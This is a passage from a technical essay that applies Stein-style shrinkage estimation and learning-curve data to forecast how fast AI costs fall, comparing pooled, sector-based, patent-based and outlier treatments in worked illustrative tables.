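The mathematics of shrinkage began with Stein (1956), *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, whose result many statisticians found hard to believe. The paper considers several unknown quantities, each measured once with the same known amount of noise. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein proved that with three or more quantities, some other rule has a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true values are. No such rule exists for one or two quantities.

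His informal argument was that noise spreads measurements out. If there are n quantities and the noise in each measurement has variance 1, the squared measurements add up to about n more than the squared true values. The raw measurements are therefore too far from the centre as a group, and pulling them in gives better estimates.

Stein and Willard James published a simple rule for doing this in 1961. Few people used it, and Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, set out to show that it was practical. They also explained why it works. If the true values come from a normal distribution, the best estimate is the weighted average derived above, but nobody knows the spread b. The scatter of the measurements provides an estimate of it. With k measurements, a noise variance of s² and V for the sum of squared deviations from their average, the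 rule is:

estimate = average + (1 − (k − 3) · s²/V) · (measurement − average)

The bracket in the middle is an estimate of W.

Efron and Morris tried the rule on 18 baseball players in the 1970 season, using each player's batting average (the share of attempts that ended in a hit) over his first 45 attempts to predict his average over the rest of the season. The rule kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average. That cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. The eight players with the best early averages all did worse afterwards, and nine of the other ten did better.

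Their second example is closer to AI's situation because the noise varied from city to city. Blood tests on 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador gave an infection rate for each city, relative to what its age mix would predict. The city with the highest rate was 29% above expectation, but its standard error was 30 points. Shrinkage cut the estimate to 3.5% and moved the city from first place to twelfth. The second-highest city, at 21% with a standard error of 4 points, dropped only to 19% and took first place. Shrinkage can likewise move the technology with the steepest measured trend out of first place if its record is noisy enough.

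In *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, Lindley and Smith (1972) built a general theory around the weighted average, with any number of levels. They observed that shrinkage moves extreme values the most. They also showed that shrinkage beats the raw measurements on average if the variance of the true values is less than 2b² + s², with b² at its assumed value. A forecaster can therefore underestimate the spread quite badly and still get better estimates on average.

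These results concern the total error over the whole group, but someone forecasting AI cares about the error for AI. Stein wrote in 1956 that if only one quantity matters, the presence of the others "cannot make our task any easier". He worked out a bad case in which one of n true values lies far from the rest. The expected squared error for that value rises to about n/4 times that of the raw measurement, as much as the error of all the others combined. With 53 technologies and equal noise, that would be about 13 times the raw measurement's error.

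Efron and Morris deliberately included a player of this kind, Roberto Clemente, in their sample. He batted 0.400 over his first 45 attempts, shrinkage predicted 0.290, and he went on to bat 0.346, so the shrunk estimate missed by slightly more than the raw one. They then limited how far shrinkage could move any estimate from the player's early average. One version of this cap gave Clemente 0.334 and also lowered the total error. But it worsened the least accurate prediction, for Thurman Munson, who batted 0.178 early and 0.316 later, because it held his estimate near his bad start. Efron and Morris expected the cap to help Clemente because they knew his record from other years. An argument for exempting AI from shrinkage needs similar evidence from outside the five data points.

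So shrinking AI's rate has to be justified by the second level of the model rather than by Stein's theorem. The second level treats AI's true rate as a draw from the same distribution as the other technologies' rates. Lindley and Smith insisted that this assumption must be realistic in each application. For example, they noted that an analyst of a crop trial should not pool the control varieties with the experimental ones.

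### What the 53 rates provide

The 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table have an average log rate of 0.108, with a standard deviation of 0.154. The five fast technologies pull the average above the median of 0.07, so only six technologies improve faster than the average.

The standard deviation of 0.154 overstates the true spread because, as Stein explained, part of the scatter in the measured rates is noise in each record. This noise contributes a variance of 0.0018, the average of K²/m over the 53 technologies. Subtracting it from the observed variance of 0.0237 (0.154 squared) leaves about 0.0219 for the real differences, so the true spread is about 0.148. The correction is small because most of the records are steady. DNA sequencing alone accounts for about 60% of the correction.

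The calculations below keep the uncorrected 0.154 and a rounded average of 0.11. Applied to the fast technologies and to solar modules, the model gives these estimates:

| Technology | Yearly changes | Volatility | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Shrunk rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 33 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Transistors | 37 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Computer memory | 36 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
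| Hard disks | 19 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Laser diodes | 12 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| DNA sequencing | 12 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Shrinkage barely changes the estimated rates of technologies with long records, but it moves DNA sequencing, which has the highest measured rate of all, below hard disks, transistors and memory. Anyone who finds that ranking absurd has a reason to distrust the normal model for fast technologies in general, not just for AI.

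The spread also depends heavily on which technologies are included. DNA sequencing contributes 44% of the squared deviations from the average, and the five fast technologies together contribute 89%. Without DNA sequencing, the standard deviation falls from 0.154 to 0.116, and the rates of the other fast technologies shrink further towards the average. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies whose improvement was not statistically significant, which raised the average; including them lowers it to about 0.09. This exclusion is a small case of the selection that pooling is supposed to correct, and the published learning-curve studies behind the database may also have favoured successes.

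### The AI example under two levels of noise

Everything now depends on the volatility of the AI series. The calculations in this part are an illustration and not a published forecast.

Farmer and Lafond's straight-line relationship between rate and volatility, extended to a rate of 1.10, gives a volatility of 0.86:

1. The squared standard error is 0.86²/5, or 0.148.
2. The weight on AI's own rate is 0.0237/(0.0237 + 0.148), or 0.14.
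3. The shrunk rate is 0.11 + 0.14 · (1.10 − 0.11), or 0.25.

Suppose instead that AI's costs fall fairly steadily, with a volatility of 0.20, a little below that of transistors:

1. The squared standard error is 0.20²/5, or 0.008.
2. The weight is 0.0237/(0.0237 + 0.008), or 0.75.
3. The shrunk rate is 0.11 + 0.75 · (1.10 − 0.11), or 0.85.

A rate of cost decline is easier to understand as a waiting time. The cost falls a thousandfold in 6.91/r years, where r is the annual log rate of decline and 6.91 is the natural logarithm of 1,000.

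| Assumption about AI | Weight on AI's own rate | Estimated rate | Fall in cost over ten years | Years to a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 1 | 1.10 | 60,000-fold | 6 |
| Volatility 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 5,000-fold | 8 |
| Volatility 0.24 (as for transistors) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2,300-fold | 9 |
| Volatility 0.54 (Farmer and Lafond's curved fit) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 50-fold | 17 |
| Volatility 0.86 (their straight-line fit) | 0.14 | 0.25 | 12-fold | 28 |
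| Complete pooling | 0 | 0.11 | 3-fold | 63 |

Shrinkage adds two years to the wait if volatility is 0.20 and 22 years if it is 0.86. The waiting time is inversely proportional to the rate, so the same cut in the rate adds far more years when the rate is already low.

The volatility accounts for the gap between waits of 8 and 28 years, and the choices about the group matter much less. At a volatility of 0.86, using the corrected spread of 0.148 moves the wait from 28 years to 29. Restoring the 13 excluded technologies moves it to 32, and dropping DNA sequencing moves it to 39.

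Pooling also changes the uncertainty. At the higher volatility, a 95% interval for AI's true rate runs from −0.03 to 0.53, so costs might not be falling at all or might be falling slightly faster than those of transistors. The interval excludes rates near 2.2, which were plausible without pooling. At the lower volatility, the interval runs from 0.70 to 1.00, which lies entirely below AI's measured rate.

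Pooling also raises the chance that AI will cost more in five years than it does now, from 2% to 27% if we treat the volatility as known and equal to 0.86. (The 6% in the earlier calculation also allowed for error in the estimated volatility.) Few people who follow AI would accept 27%, which is some evidence that 0.86 is too high or that they know something about AI that the model leaves out.

### How noisy is AI's record?

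The weight depends on the square of the volatility. The assumed volatilities of 0.86 and 0.20 differ by a factor of 4.3, so the squared standard errors differ by a factor of 18. The same five yearly changes therefore carry 18 times as much information about the true rate at the lower volatility. AI's own data get more weight than the group average after two years if the volatility is 0.20, but only after 31 years if it is 0.86.

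The higher figure is doubtful because the line behind it is extended beyond the fastest technology in the data and does not closely fit the fast technologies it does cover. The line predicts a volatility of 0.40 for transistors, 0.46 for hard disks and 0.66 for DNA sequencing, while the measured values are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.83. DNA sequencing also does much to raise the fast end of the line. Without it, the remaining fast technologies suggest that volatility rises more slowly with the rate.

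The calculation is also inconsistent. It gets a volatility of 0.86 by assuming that AI's true rate is 1.10, then concludes that the true rate is probably about 0.25. On the same line, a technology with a true rate of 0.25 should have a volatility of only 0.21. If AI's volatility were that low, its record would be reliable and the estimate would rise back above 0.8. The rate and the volatility are consistent with each other only at about 0.52 and 0.41, which puts the thousandfold fall 13 years away. A forecaster who insists on taking the volatility from other technologies should probably start from 13 years, not 28.

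There is also reason not to go straight to the steady case, because good years tend to follow good years, and five consecutive changes therefore provide less evidence than five independent ones. With the shared autocorrelation parameter of 0.63 from Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the variance of a five-year average is about 1.7 times what it would be if the changes were independent. In the steady case, this lowers the estimate from 0.85 to 0.74 and lengthens the wait from eight years to a little over nine. At a volatility of 0.86, the wait grows from 28 years to about 36.

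Published AI estimates can also be very imprecise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* discusses a 3.22-fold estimate whose interval implies a standard error of about 0.45, slightly larger than the 0.38 that a volatility of 0.86 produces. The estimate would get a weight of about 0.10. Its imprecision comes from differences between individual models and prices as well as from yearly shocks, so it is weak evidence about volatility, but the weight depends on the standard error whatever its source.

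The forecasts differ because of the volatility, which an analyst with a real series would measure directly. Five yearly changes give a poor estimate of it. If a volatility measured at 0.20 were really 0.40, the weight would drop from 0.75 to 0.43 and the wait would grow from 8 years to 13. Monthly prices would improve the volatility estimate by supplying 60 changes instead of five, but they would not improve the estimate of the rate, which would still depend only on the first and last prices.

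If AI's progress is steady, its rate fits a normal distribution across technologies poorly, and even a perfect measurement would not fix that. With a volatility of 0.86, the measured rate of 1.10 is 2.4 standard deviations above the group average, counting both noise and true spread. About one technology in 120 would show a rate that high, which is unremarkable in a group of 54. With a volatility of 0.20, AI is 5.6 standard deviations above the average, and a normal population would produce such a rate less than once in ten million draws. The steady record that justifies giving AI's own rate a weight of 0.75 is therefore also strong evidence that the group's rates are not normally distributed. A distribution with a longer tail would shrink AI's rate less.

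### Existing models that pool technologies

Nobody appears to have published a model that fits AI cost or performance series together with those of other technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. It covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues argue that the field relies on a narrow set of methods and would benefit from econometricians and historians of technology.

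*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compares AI with other technologies and finds that AI patents and publications double about every ten years, while computing resources double roughly every two. These are log rates of 0.07 and 0.35 a year, and the slower one equals the median for Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. Douglas and Verstyuk explain the fivefold gap by counting researchers as well as computing power among the inputs to AI. They treat Moore's law as a cause of AI progress, not as a sample of how fast technologies tend to improve, so they don't pool AI's rate with those of other technologies.

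The examples most similar to the AI case come from research on adoption. Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, forecast sales of new durable goods with a two-stage model. The first stage describes how sales patterns vary across a set of dissimilar earlier products, and the second expresses uncertainty about that variation. Before launch, the forecast for a new product is the average pattern of the earlier products. As sales come in, the forecast adapts to that product's own sales.

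Hoffreumon and Labhard (2022), in *Cross-country cross-technology digitalisation*, applied the same idea to 14 digital technologies in 30 countries between 2005 and 2020. They initially assumed that a completely unknown technology is some combination of all the past ones, because they wanted to avoid relying on the forecaster's belief about how similar an innovation is to earlier ones, as judgemental forecasts often do. They did not assume such a combination for the share of people who will eventually adopt a technology, and instead let the data determine the estimate early on. They also found that the speed of adoption depends much more on the technology than on the country, which implies that a new technology's adoption in other countries is a better guide to its adoption in a given country than that country's adoption of other technologies.

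Neither model forecasts cost, and both pool technologies that went on to reach the market. A more recent method addresses AI's problem more directly, although it isn't about technology. *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series* (2026) combines one short economic series with many long ones to make up for the short one's lack of data. According to the paper, if the series behave very differently, simple pooling "ends up shrinking towards the wrong location". The method therefore uses the data to sort the series into clusters and shrinks each one towards its own cluster.

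## Comparing AI with technologies that share its features

Pulling AI's rate towards the average of 53 technologies gives mid-century chemicals most of the influence. A forecaster who accepts shrinkage but doubts that polystyrene is good evidence about AI can instead pull towards the rate expected of a technology like AI. "Like AI" could mean that a technology handles information, that its patents build on widely used inventions, or that its inputs grow very quickly. These definitions give different targets, and a forecaster can easily choose among them based on how fast AI has progressed, which defeats the purpose of shrinkage.

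### A regression in place of the average

The two-level model needs one change. Where every technology used to share the average a, the average now depends on a feature x:

true rate = a + c · x + difference

Here c is how much the expected rate rises when the feature x increases by 1. If x is 1 for electronic products and 0 for all others, a is the average rate of the other products and a + c is the average rate of electronic products. The shrinkage formula is the same as before, with a + c · x as its target.

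Adding a shared feature to the model usually raises the target toward which AI's estimate is pulled. It also leaves less unexplained variation between technologies, which strengthens the pull. These two effects can work against each other, so a more relevant comparison group doesn't always give a higher estimate for AI.

### The five fast technologies

Farmer and Lafond's five fast technologies (laser diodes, computer memory, transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing) have log rates that average 0.546, with a standard deviation of 0.183 and so a variance of 0.0334. The AI example's squared standard error is still 0.148 at a volatility of 0.86 and 0.008 at 0.20. As an illustration and not a published forecast:

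1. At a volatility of 0.86, the weight on AI's own rate is 0.0334/(0.0334 + 0.148), or 0.18. The shrunk rate is 0.546 + 0.18 · (1.10 − 0.546), or 0.65.
2. At a volatility of 0.20, the weight is 0.0334/(0.0334 + 0.008), or 0.81, and the shrunk rate is 0.99.

With the high volatility, the wait for a thousandfold fall in cost drops from 28 years to 11, but with the low volatility it drops only from 8 years to 7, because AI's own record already largely determines the estimate.

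Five rates are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the rates are normally distributed, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.53. At the high volatility, those two values give AI rates of 0.59 and 0.91.

The bigger problem is circularity, because the feature these five technologies share is speed. If sector made no difference and all 53 rates came from one normal distribution with a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.154, the top five would still average about 0.38 through selection alone. A forecaster who put AI in this group because AI is also fast would be using the same five data points to choose the target and to estimate the rate, so any luck in the record would raise both.

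Selection can't be the whole explanation, though. The real top five average 0.55 instead of 0.38, and a wide gap separates them from the rest. Four of the five are also electronic, which a forecaster could have known before seeing any prices. The fifth, DNA sequencing, is in the group only because it improved quickly.

### Groups chosen by function

A forecaster who defined the group in advance as "electronic products" would have to drop DNA sequencing and add some slower technologies. These include solar modules, which are semiconductors and improved at 0.10, and black-and-white televisions, which improved at 0.06 in Lafond and colleagues' table.

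Another collection lets forecasters choose technologies by function with less guesswork. Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) divides technology into domains, each a set of products that serve the same function using the same scientific principles. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives measured rates for 30 of them, from hybrid corn at 0.012 to optical telecommunication at 0.651. The rates average 0.38 for the eight domains that compute, store or transmit information, and 0.10 for the nine that store, convert or transmit energy. The fastest energy domain, electrical power transmission at 0.149, improves only slightly faster than the slowest information domain, telecommunication over electrical cables at 0.143.

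The table reruns the AI example with each group.

| Comparison group | Average log rate | Spread | AI's rate, volatility 0.86 | AI's rate, volatility 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 53 technologies | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| The five fast ones | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| The same without DNA sequencing | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Those four, solar modules and televisions | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
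| Eight information domains | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

At the high volatility, any of the narrower groups gives AI a rate of 0.48 or more, about double the rate from the full collection. The choice among the narrower groups matters much less. At the low volatility, the four electronic technologies give AI a lower rate than all 53 do (0.80 against 0.85), because their rates are so similar that a rate of 1.10 is implausible for a fifth member under the model.

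The information domains probably set the target too low for a cost forecast, because several of the measures leave out price. Triulzi and Magee measured computers by calculations per second, regardless of the machine's price, and chips by the number of transistors on each one, which grew at a rate of 0.36. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a transistor fell at a rate of 0.50.

Grouping by function is more convincing if there is a reason why information technologies should improve faster. Basnet and Magee (2016) offer one in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*. In their model, inventors make progress by combining existing ideas, and the growing stock of ideas produces exponential improvement in every domain. The rate differs between domains for two reasons. In some domains, changing one component disturbs many others, so the product can use fewer new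 ideas. Performance also depends more strongly on design parameters, such as size, in some domains than in others.

The argument about disturbance draws on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who pointed out that machines built to carry power can't be as modular as chips built to process information. Their parts have to match each other to transfer power efficiently, and one part often has to do several jobs to keep the machine small. Side effects such as corrosion in batteries also take up engineers' time.

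AI handles information, so this theory implies that it should be among the faster-improving technologies. It is harder to say where it falls among them, because training adjusts all of a neural network's parameters together, which makes it unclear what would count as a separate component.

### Predicting rates from patents

Sector is a crude feature, and patents allow a finer one. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, tested many patent statistics as predictors of the 30 measured rates. The most reliable was how central the patents that a domain cites are in the whole citation network. It works as follows:

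1. Build a network of the 5.26 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015, with a link for every citation.
2. Give each patent a centrality score, which is high when many chains of citations pass through it.
3. For each patent in a domain, average the scores of the patents it cites.
4. Compare that average with its value in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the network, and rank the result against patents filed in the same year. This makes old and new patents comparable.
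5. Average the ranks over the domain, and regress the logarithm of the domain's measured rate on the result.

A domain has high centrality if its inventors build on inventions that many other technologies also build on. The correlation between centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate is about 0.8, so centrality accounts for about 64% of the variance in that logarithm (0.8 squared). One plausible reason is that central domains benefit from improvements made elsewhere.

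The remaining 36% leaves room for large errors. For the 30 domains that calibrated the method, Triulzi and Magee list estimated rates beside measured ones. By root mean square, the estimates miss by a factor of 1.9, and nine of the 30 miss by more than a factor of two. These are some of the pairs:

| Domain | Measured rate | Rate estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | 0.65 | 0.38 |
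| Memory chips | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Integrated circuits | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Electronic computation | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The patent method does well on chips but badly on genome sequencing. In Farmer and Lafond's series, which covers mostly later years, sequencing costs fall at a rate of 0.84, seven times the patent estimate. A forecast based on patents would have missed this trend, the fastest after AI itself in the AI example's comparison.

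### From 30 domains to 1,757

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee applied the method to nearly the whole American patent system, sorting the patents into 1,757 domains and estimating a rate for each. The estimates are below 25% a year for 82.7% of the domains, and the 20 fastest domains are all software. In a later version of the study, described in MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* (2021), the rates range from 2% for hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for software that exchanges information over several channels.

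These domains have an advantage over the 53 cost curves as a reference group. A technology could be included without a published learning-curve study, so mid-century chemicals no longer dominate. But their rates are predictions. Anuraag Singh, the lead author, told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in software. None of the 30 domains used for calibration is a software domain, so nobody has used measured software rates to check the finding that software improves fastest.

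The percentages are also ambiguous. A rate of 216% could be an exponent of 2.16, which multiplies performance 8.7-fold each year, or a yearly gain of 216%, which multiplies it 3.2-fold. Singh and colleagues use the rate as an exponent in their equation, although their tables label it as a percentage change per year. Triulzi and Magee likewise define a rate as the slope of log performance against time. The 65% often given as the top of the measured range is therefore a log rate of 0.65, or a yearly gain of 92%.

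MIT News gives two figures for integrated chips. The 36.5% in its chart appears to be an exponent, since it is close to the 0.363 that Triulzi and Magee measured. The 42% in its text appears to be a yearly gain, since it is close to the 41% that comes from doubling every two years. For the fastest software, reading the figure as an exponent instead of a yearly gain nearly triples the predicted progress in a single year.

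### What patents imply for AI

The tables in Singh and colleagues list no machine-learning domain. The nearest is image analysis, at 42.1, or a log rate of 0.42. That is above the 0.36 measured for integrated circuits but less than half the 1.10 in the AI example.

The patent-based estimate can serve as a target for shrinkage if its own error sets the spread. The estimate is 0.42 and typically misses by a factor of 1.9, which corresponds to a spread of roughly 0.26. AI's rate then comes to 0.63 at a volatility of 0.86 and 1.03 at a volatility of 0.20. Because the errors are multiplicative, a distribution with a longer upper tail would describe them better, and it would raise the first figure to about 0.70. Patents therefore give nearly the same answer as the five fast technologies, without the need to choose a group for its speed.

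Image analysis may be the wrong domain for AI, and the choice of domain strongly affects the estimate. If AI belonged with the fastest software, whose rate is 2.16, the target would be above AI's own rate and shrinkage would raise the estimate to about 1.18.

That result deserves little trust, because the fastest estimates lie far outside the range of the calibration data. The highest measured rate among the 30 domains is 0.65. The method estimated a higher rate than that for only one of them, electronic computation, at 1.02, but its measured rate was 0.33. Since the regression predicts the logarithm of the rate, an error in its slope causes an error in the estimated rate that grows exponentially with centrality. This would affect the software domains at the top the most.

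The patents also stop in June 2015, two years before researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Each domain's estimate reflects only the inventions its patents had cited by then. Image analysis researchers were already adopting neural networks by 2015, but a rate estimated from decades of earlier patents is weak evidence about what followed. AI researchers also publish much of their work as papers and code, which counts of citations between patents leave out.

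### Ordinary learning, exceptional growth in inputs

Under Wright's law, a log rate is a learning exponent multiplied by the growth of log cumulative production, so a forecaster can check whether the fast technologies are unusual in their exponents or in their production growth. The 2017 paper by Lafond and colleagues gives both figures for 51 products, including all five fast technologies except DNA sequencing.

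| Product | Log rate | Growth of log cumulative production | Learning exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Computer memory | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Laser diodes | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Solar modules | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Median of the 51 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

The fast products stand out because their cumulative production grew about five to seven times as fast as the median. No other product had a growth rate above 0.42. Their exponents are less unusual. The middle half of the 51 exponents runs from 0.38 to 0.85, and the exponent for laser diodes is below that range even though their price fell by a quarter every year.

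AI may have a typical learning exponent but unusually fast growth in inputs. If so, a forecaster should pool its exponent with those of other technologies, but not its input growth.

The choice of input matters because AI has no obvious equivalent of the number of panels made. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives two candidates. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (a log growth of 1.61), and that of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (a log growth of 0.92). When a quantity grows at a steady exponential rate for long enough, its running total grows at the same rate, so either figure can stand in for the growth of cumulative production.

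Dividing 1.10 by these figures gives AI a learning exponent of 0.68 on training compute and 1.20 on chips sold. The first is the same as computer memory's, but the second would be very odd. Seven products in the table have exponents above 1, but the cumulative production of each grew by less than 6% a year, and dividing by such a small number makes an exponent large and unreliable. None of the faster-growing products has an exponent above 0.92.

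The exponents can then go through the same shrinkage formula. The target is the median of 0.61. The spread is 0.35, which is what the middle half of the exponents would imply if they followed a normal distribution. This is again an illustration, at the high volatility of 0.86:

| Input | AI's own exponent | Shrunk exponent | AI's rate if inputs keep growing as now | AI's rate if inputs grow like transistor output (0.58) |
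|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 5-fold a year | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Chips sold, 2.5-fold a year | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

At this volatility, pooling rates cuts AI's estimated rate of progress from 1.10 to 0.25. Pooling exponents barely changes it when training compute is the input, because AI's exponent is already close to the median. The noise in AI's record also matters less, because converting the measured rate to an exponent divides any error by 1.61, the growth rate of training compute.

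The cost forecast now depends on how fast companies' purchases of computing power grow, which may be no easier to predict than cost itself. On the training-compute row, a thousandfold fall in cost takes 7 years if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, 18 years if it slows to the pace of transistor production, and nearly 90 years if it slows to the median product's growth rate of 0.12.

The methods also differ in how they handle a slowdown in input growth. Extrapolating AI's own rate fails to anticipate the slowdown, while pooling rates across technologies lowers the AI forecast from the start, even if compute keeps growing fivefold. Pooling exponents lowers the forecast only once input growth slows.

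### Learning or the calendar

All of this assumes that growth in inputs causes the fall in cost. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that the usual way of estimating learning exponents can't establish that. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) restates his model before testing its premise. In that model, costs fall partly through experience and partly through a trend that would continue whatever the product's own output, for example because other industries develop better materials. The model also assumes that cheaper products sell more.

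With w for the true learning exponent, h for the yearly trend, d for the growth in demand that would happen at constant prices, k for how strongly demand responds to price, and g for the growth of log production:

1. Log rate = h + w · g
2. Growth of production: g = d + k · (log rate)
3. Solve the two together and divide: apparent exponent = log rate/g = (h + w · d)/(d + k · h)

Suppose w is 0.20, h is 0.05, d is 0.10 and k is 1. Costs fall by 0.0875 a year and production grows by 0.1875, so the apparent exponent is 0.47, more than twice the true value of 0.20. An analyst who used 0.47 to predict the effect of slower production growth would greatly overestimate the resulting drop in the rate of progress. The apparent exponent equals the true one only if h is zero.

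Adding a time trend to the regression usually doesn't fix this as it should, because cumulative production tends to grow too smoothly for the regression to separate its effect from that of time. When Nordhaus added a trend to his own series, some exponents changed by more than a factor of ten.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production during the Second World War because output rose steeply, levelled off and fell instead of growing smoothly. Battlefield needs also drove demand far more than price did, which weakened the effect of cost on production. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 vehicles in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously.

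They assembled three data sets and, within each, estimated a single exponent and a single trend for all products, which is complete pooling.

| Data set | What it covers | Exponent without a trend | Exponent with a trend | Share of the cost decline due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.25 | 0.22 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 military products, one early and one late cost each | 0.10 | 0.06 | 60% |
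| Contract prices | indices for the War Department and its branches | 0.19 | 0.11 | 54% |

They conclude that experience and the trend contributed roughly equally. Experience therefore lowers costs, which supports pooling exponents. But the exponents in the 2017 table probably include some progress that would have happened anyway.

The evidence is strongest for labour productivity, where the result survived most changes of method. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared once each branch had its own trend, but the errors were too wide to rule out the original estimate. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also had to guess how much factories had made of each product before the war, but the trend's share stayed below about 70% under a very wide range of guesses. They had no monthly data on research spending, which grew very fast during the war and could have inflated the estimates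 of both the exponent and the trend.

In their 2017 paper, Lafond and colleagues mention separate evidence for a trend. Magee's group found that costs kept falling exponentially even in domains where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

An equal split would considerably reduce the effect of a slowdown in AI's inputs. The table below keeps AI's measured rate of 1.10 and training compute as the input, so only the division of credit differs. The last row shows what would happen if companies stopped raising their spending and compute grew only as fast as chips improve per dollar, a rate Epoch AI puts at 1.49-fold a year.

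| Growth of compute | Rate if it all comes from experience | Rate if half comes from a trend | Rate if it all comes from a trend | Years to a thousandfold fall, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 6, 6, 6 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 11, 8, 6 |
| 1.8-fold a year | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 17, 9, 6 |
| 1.49-fold a year | 0.27 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 25, 10, 6 |

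An even split is only a rough guide for AI. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas AI companies keep replacing their models. The time trend might also be smaller in AI. Better algorithms could look like progress that comes with time, but if researchers need ever more compute to find them, algorithmic progress would slow down along with the inputs.

A change in the growth of AI chip sales could help separate the effect of experience from that of a time trend. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, which roughly halves its log growth. If chips sold are the right input and experience alone lowers AI's costs, their yearly fall should also have slowed by about half, after a delay while the running total caught up, whereas a time trend alone would imply no slowdown. An analyst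 with a consistent price series on both sides of 2024 could look for the difference, although five noisy yearly changes would probably be too few to find it.

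## Treating AI as an outlier

A forecaster can use sector, patents or learning exponents to choose a group of past technologies to compare AI with. Treating AI as an outlier means using no such group. On this view, the progress rates of polyethylene and beer are not evidence about AI's rate, and a forecast for AI should stay close to the 1.10 a year in AI's own record.

Part of the case for treating AI as an outlier is statistical, because a steady record of 1.10 a year is almost impossible under a normal distribution fitted to the other technologies. The rest concerns causes. Polyethylene gets cheaper because engineers build bigger and better plants, whereas AI models write code and run experiments, which is much of the work of building the next AI model. If different causes drive progress in AI, an average over chemical plants is little help in forecasting it, and shrinking towards that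 average mostly adds error. AI would then be Stein's bad case, the unusual group member whose estimate takes on most of the error that shrinkage adds.

### How far out is 1.10?

The 53 improving technologies have an average log rate of 0.108 and a standard deviation of 0.154, so 1.10 lies 6.4 standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution would produce a value that high less than once in ten billion draws.

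But a normal distribution describes these rates badly even without AI. With this average and spread, it implies that about a quarter of technologies get more expensive over time, but only two of the 66 in Farmer and Lafond's full table do, crude oil and nuclear electricity. It also implies that a rate as far from the average as DNA sequencing's, 4.8 standard deviations, has about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

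Quantities that rarely fall below zero and are occasionally very large often have a more symmetrical distribution in logarithms. Here the logarithm is of the rate itself, so an increase from 0.05 to 0.10 counts the same as one from 0.5 to 1.0. The logarithms of the 53 rates average −2.69, equivalent to a rate of 0.068, and their standard deviation is 0.86. The logarithm of AI's rate is 0.095, which is 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If the logarithms are normally distributed, there is about a 3% chance that the fastest of 54 technologies would be at least this fast. That is unusual but hardly proof that AI belongs to a different population.

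The shrinkage formula works the same way on this scale. As an illustration, with AI's volatility at 0.86:

1. The standard error of AI's rate is 0.385. As a share of the rate it is 0.385/1.10, or 0.35, which is roughly the standard error of the rate's logarithm. Its square is 0.122.
2. The weight on AI's own rate is 0.740/(0.740 + 0.122), or 0.86, where 0.740 is the square of the spread.
3. The shrunk logarithm is −2.69 + 0.86 · (0.095 + 2.69), or about −0.30, which is a rate of 0.74.

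(The volatility, the spread and the weight all come to 0.86 by coincidence.)

| | Rates treated as normal | Logarithms of rates treated as normal |
|---|---|---|
| AI's distance from the average | 6.4 standard deviations | 3.2 standard deviations |
| Shrunk rate, volatility 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Years to a thousandfold fall in cost | 28 | 9 |
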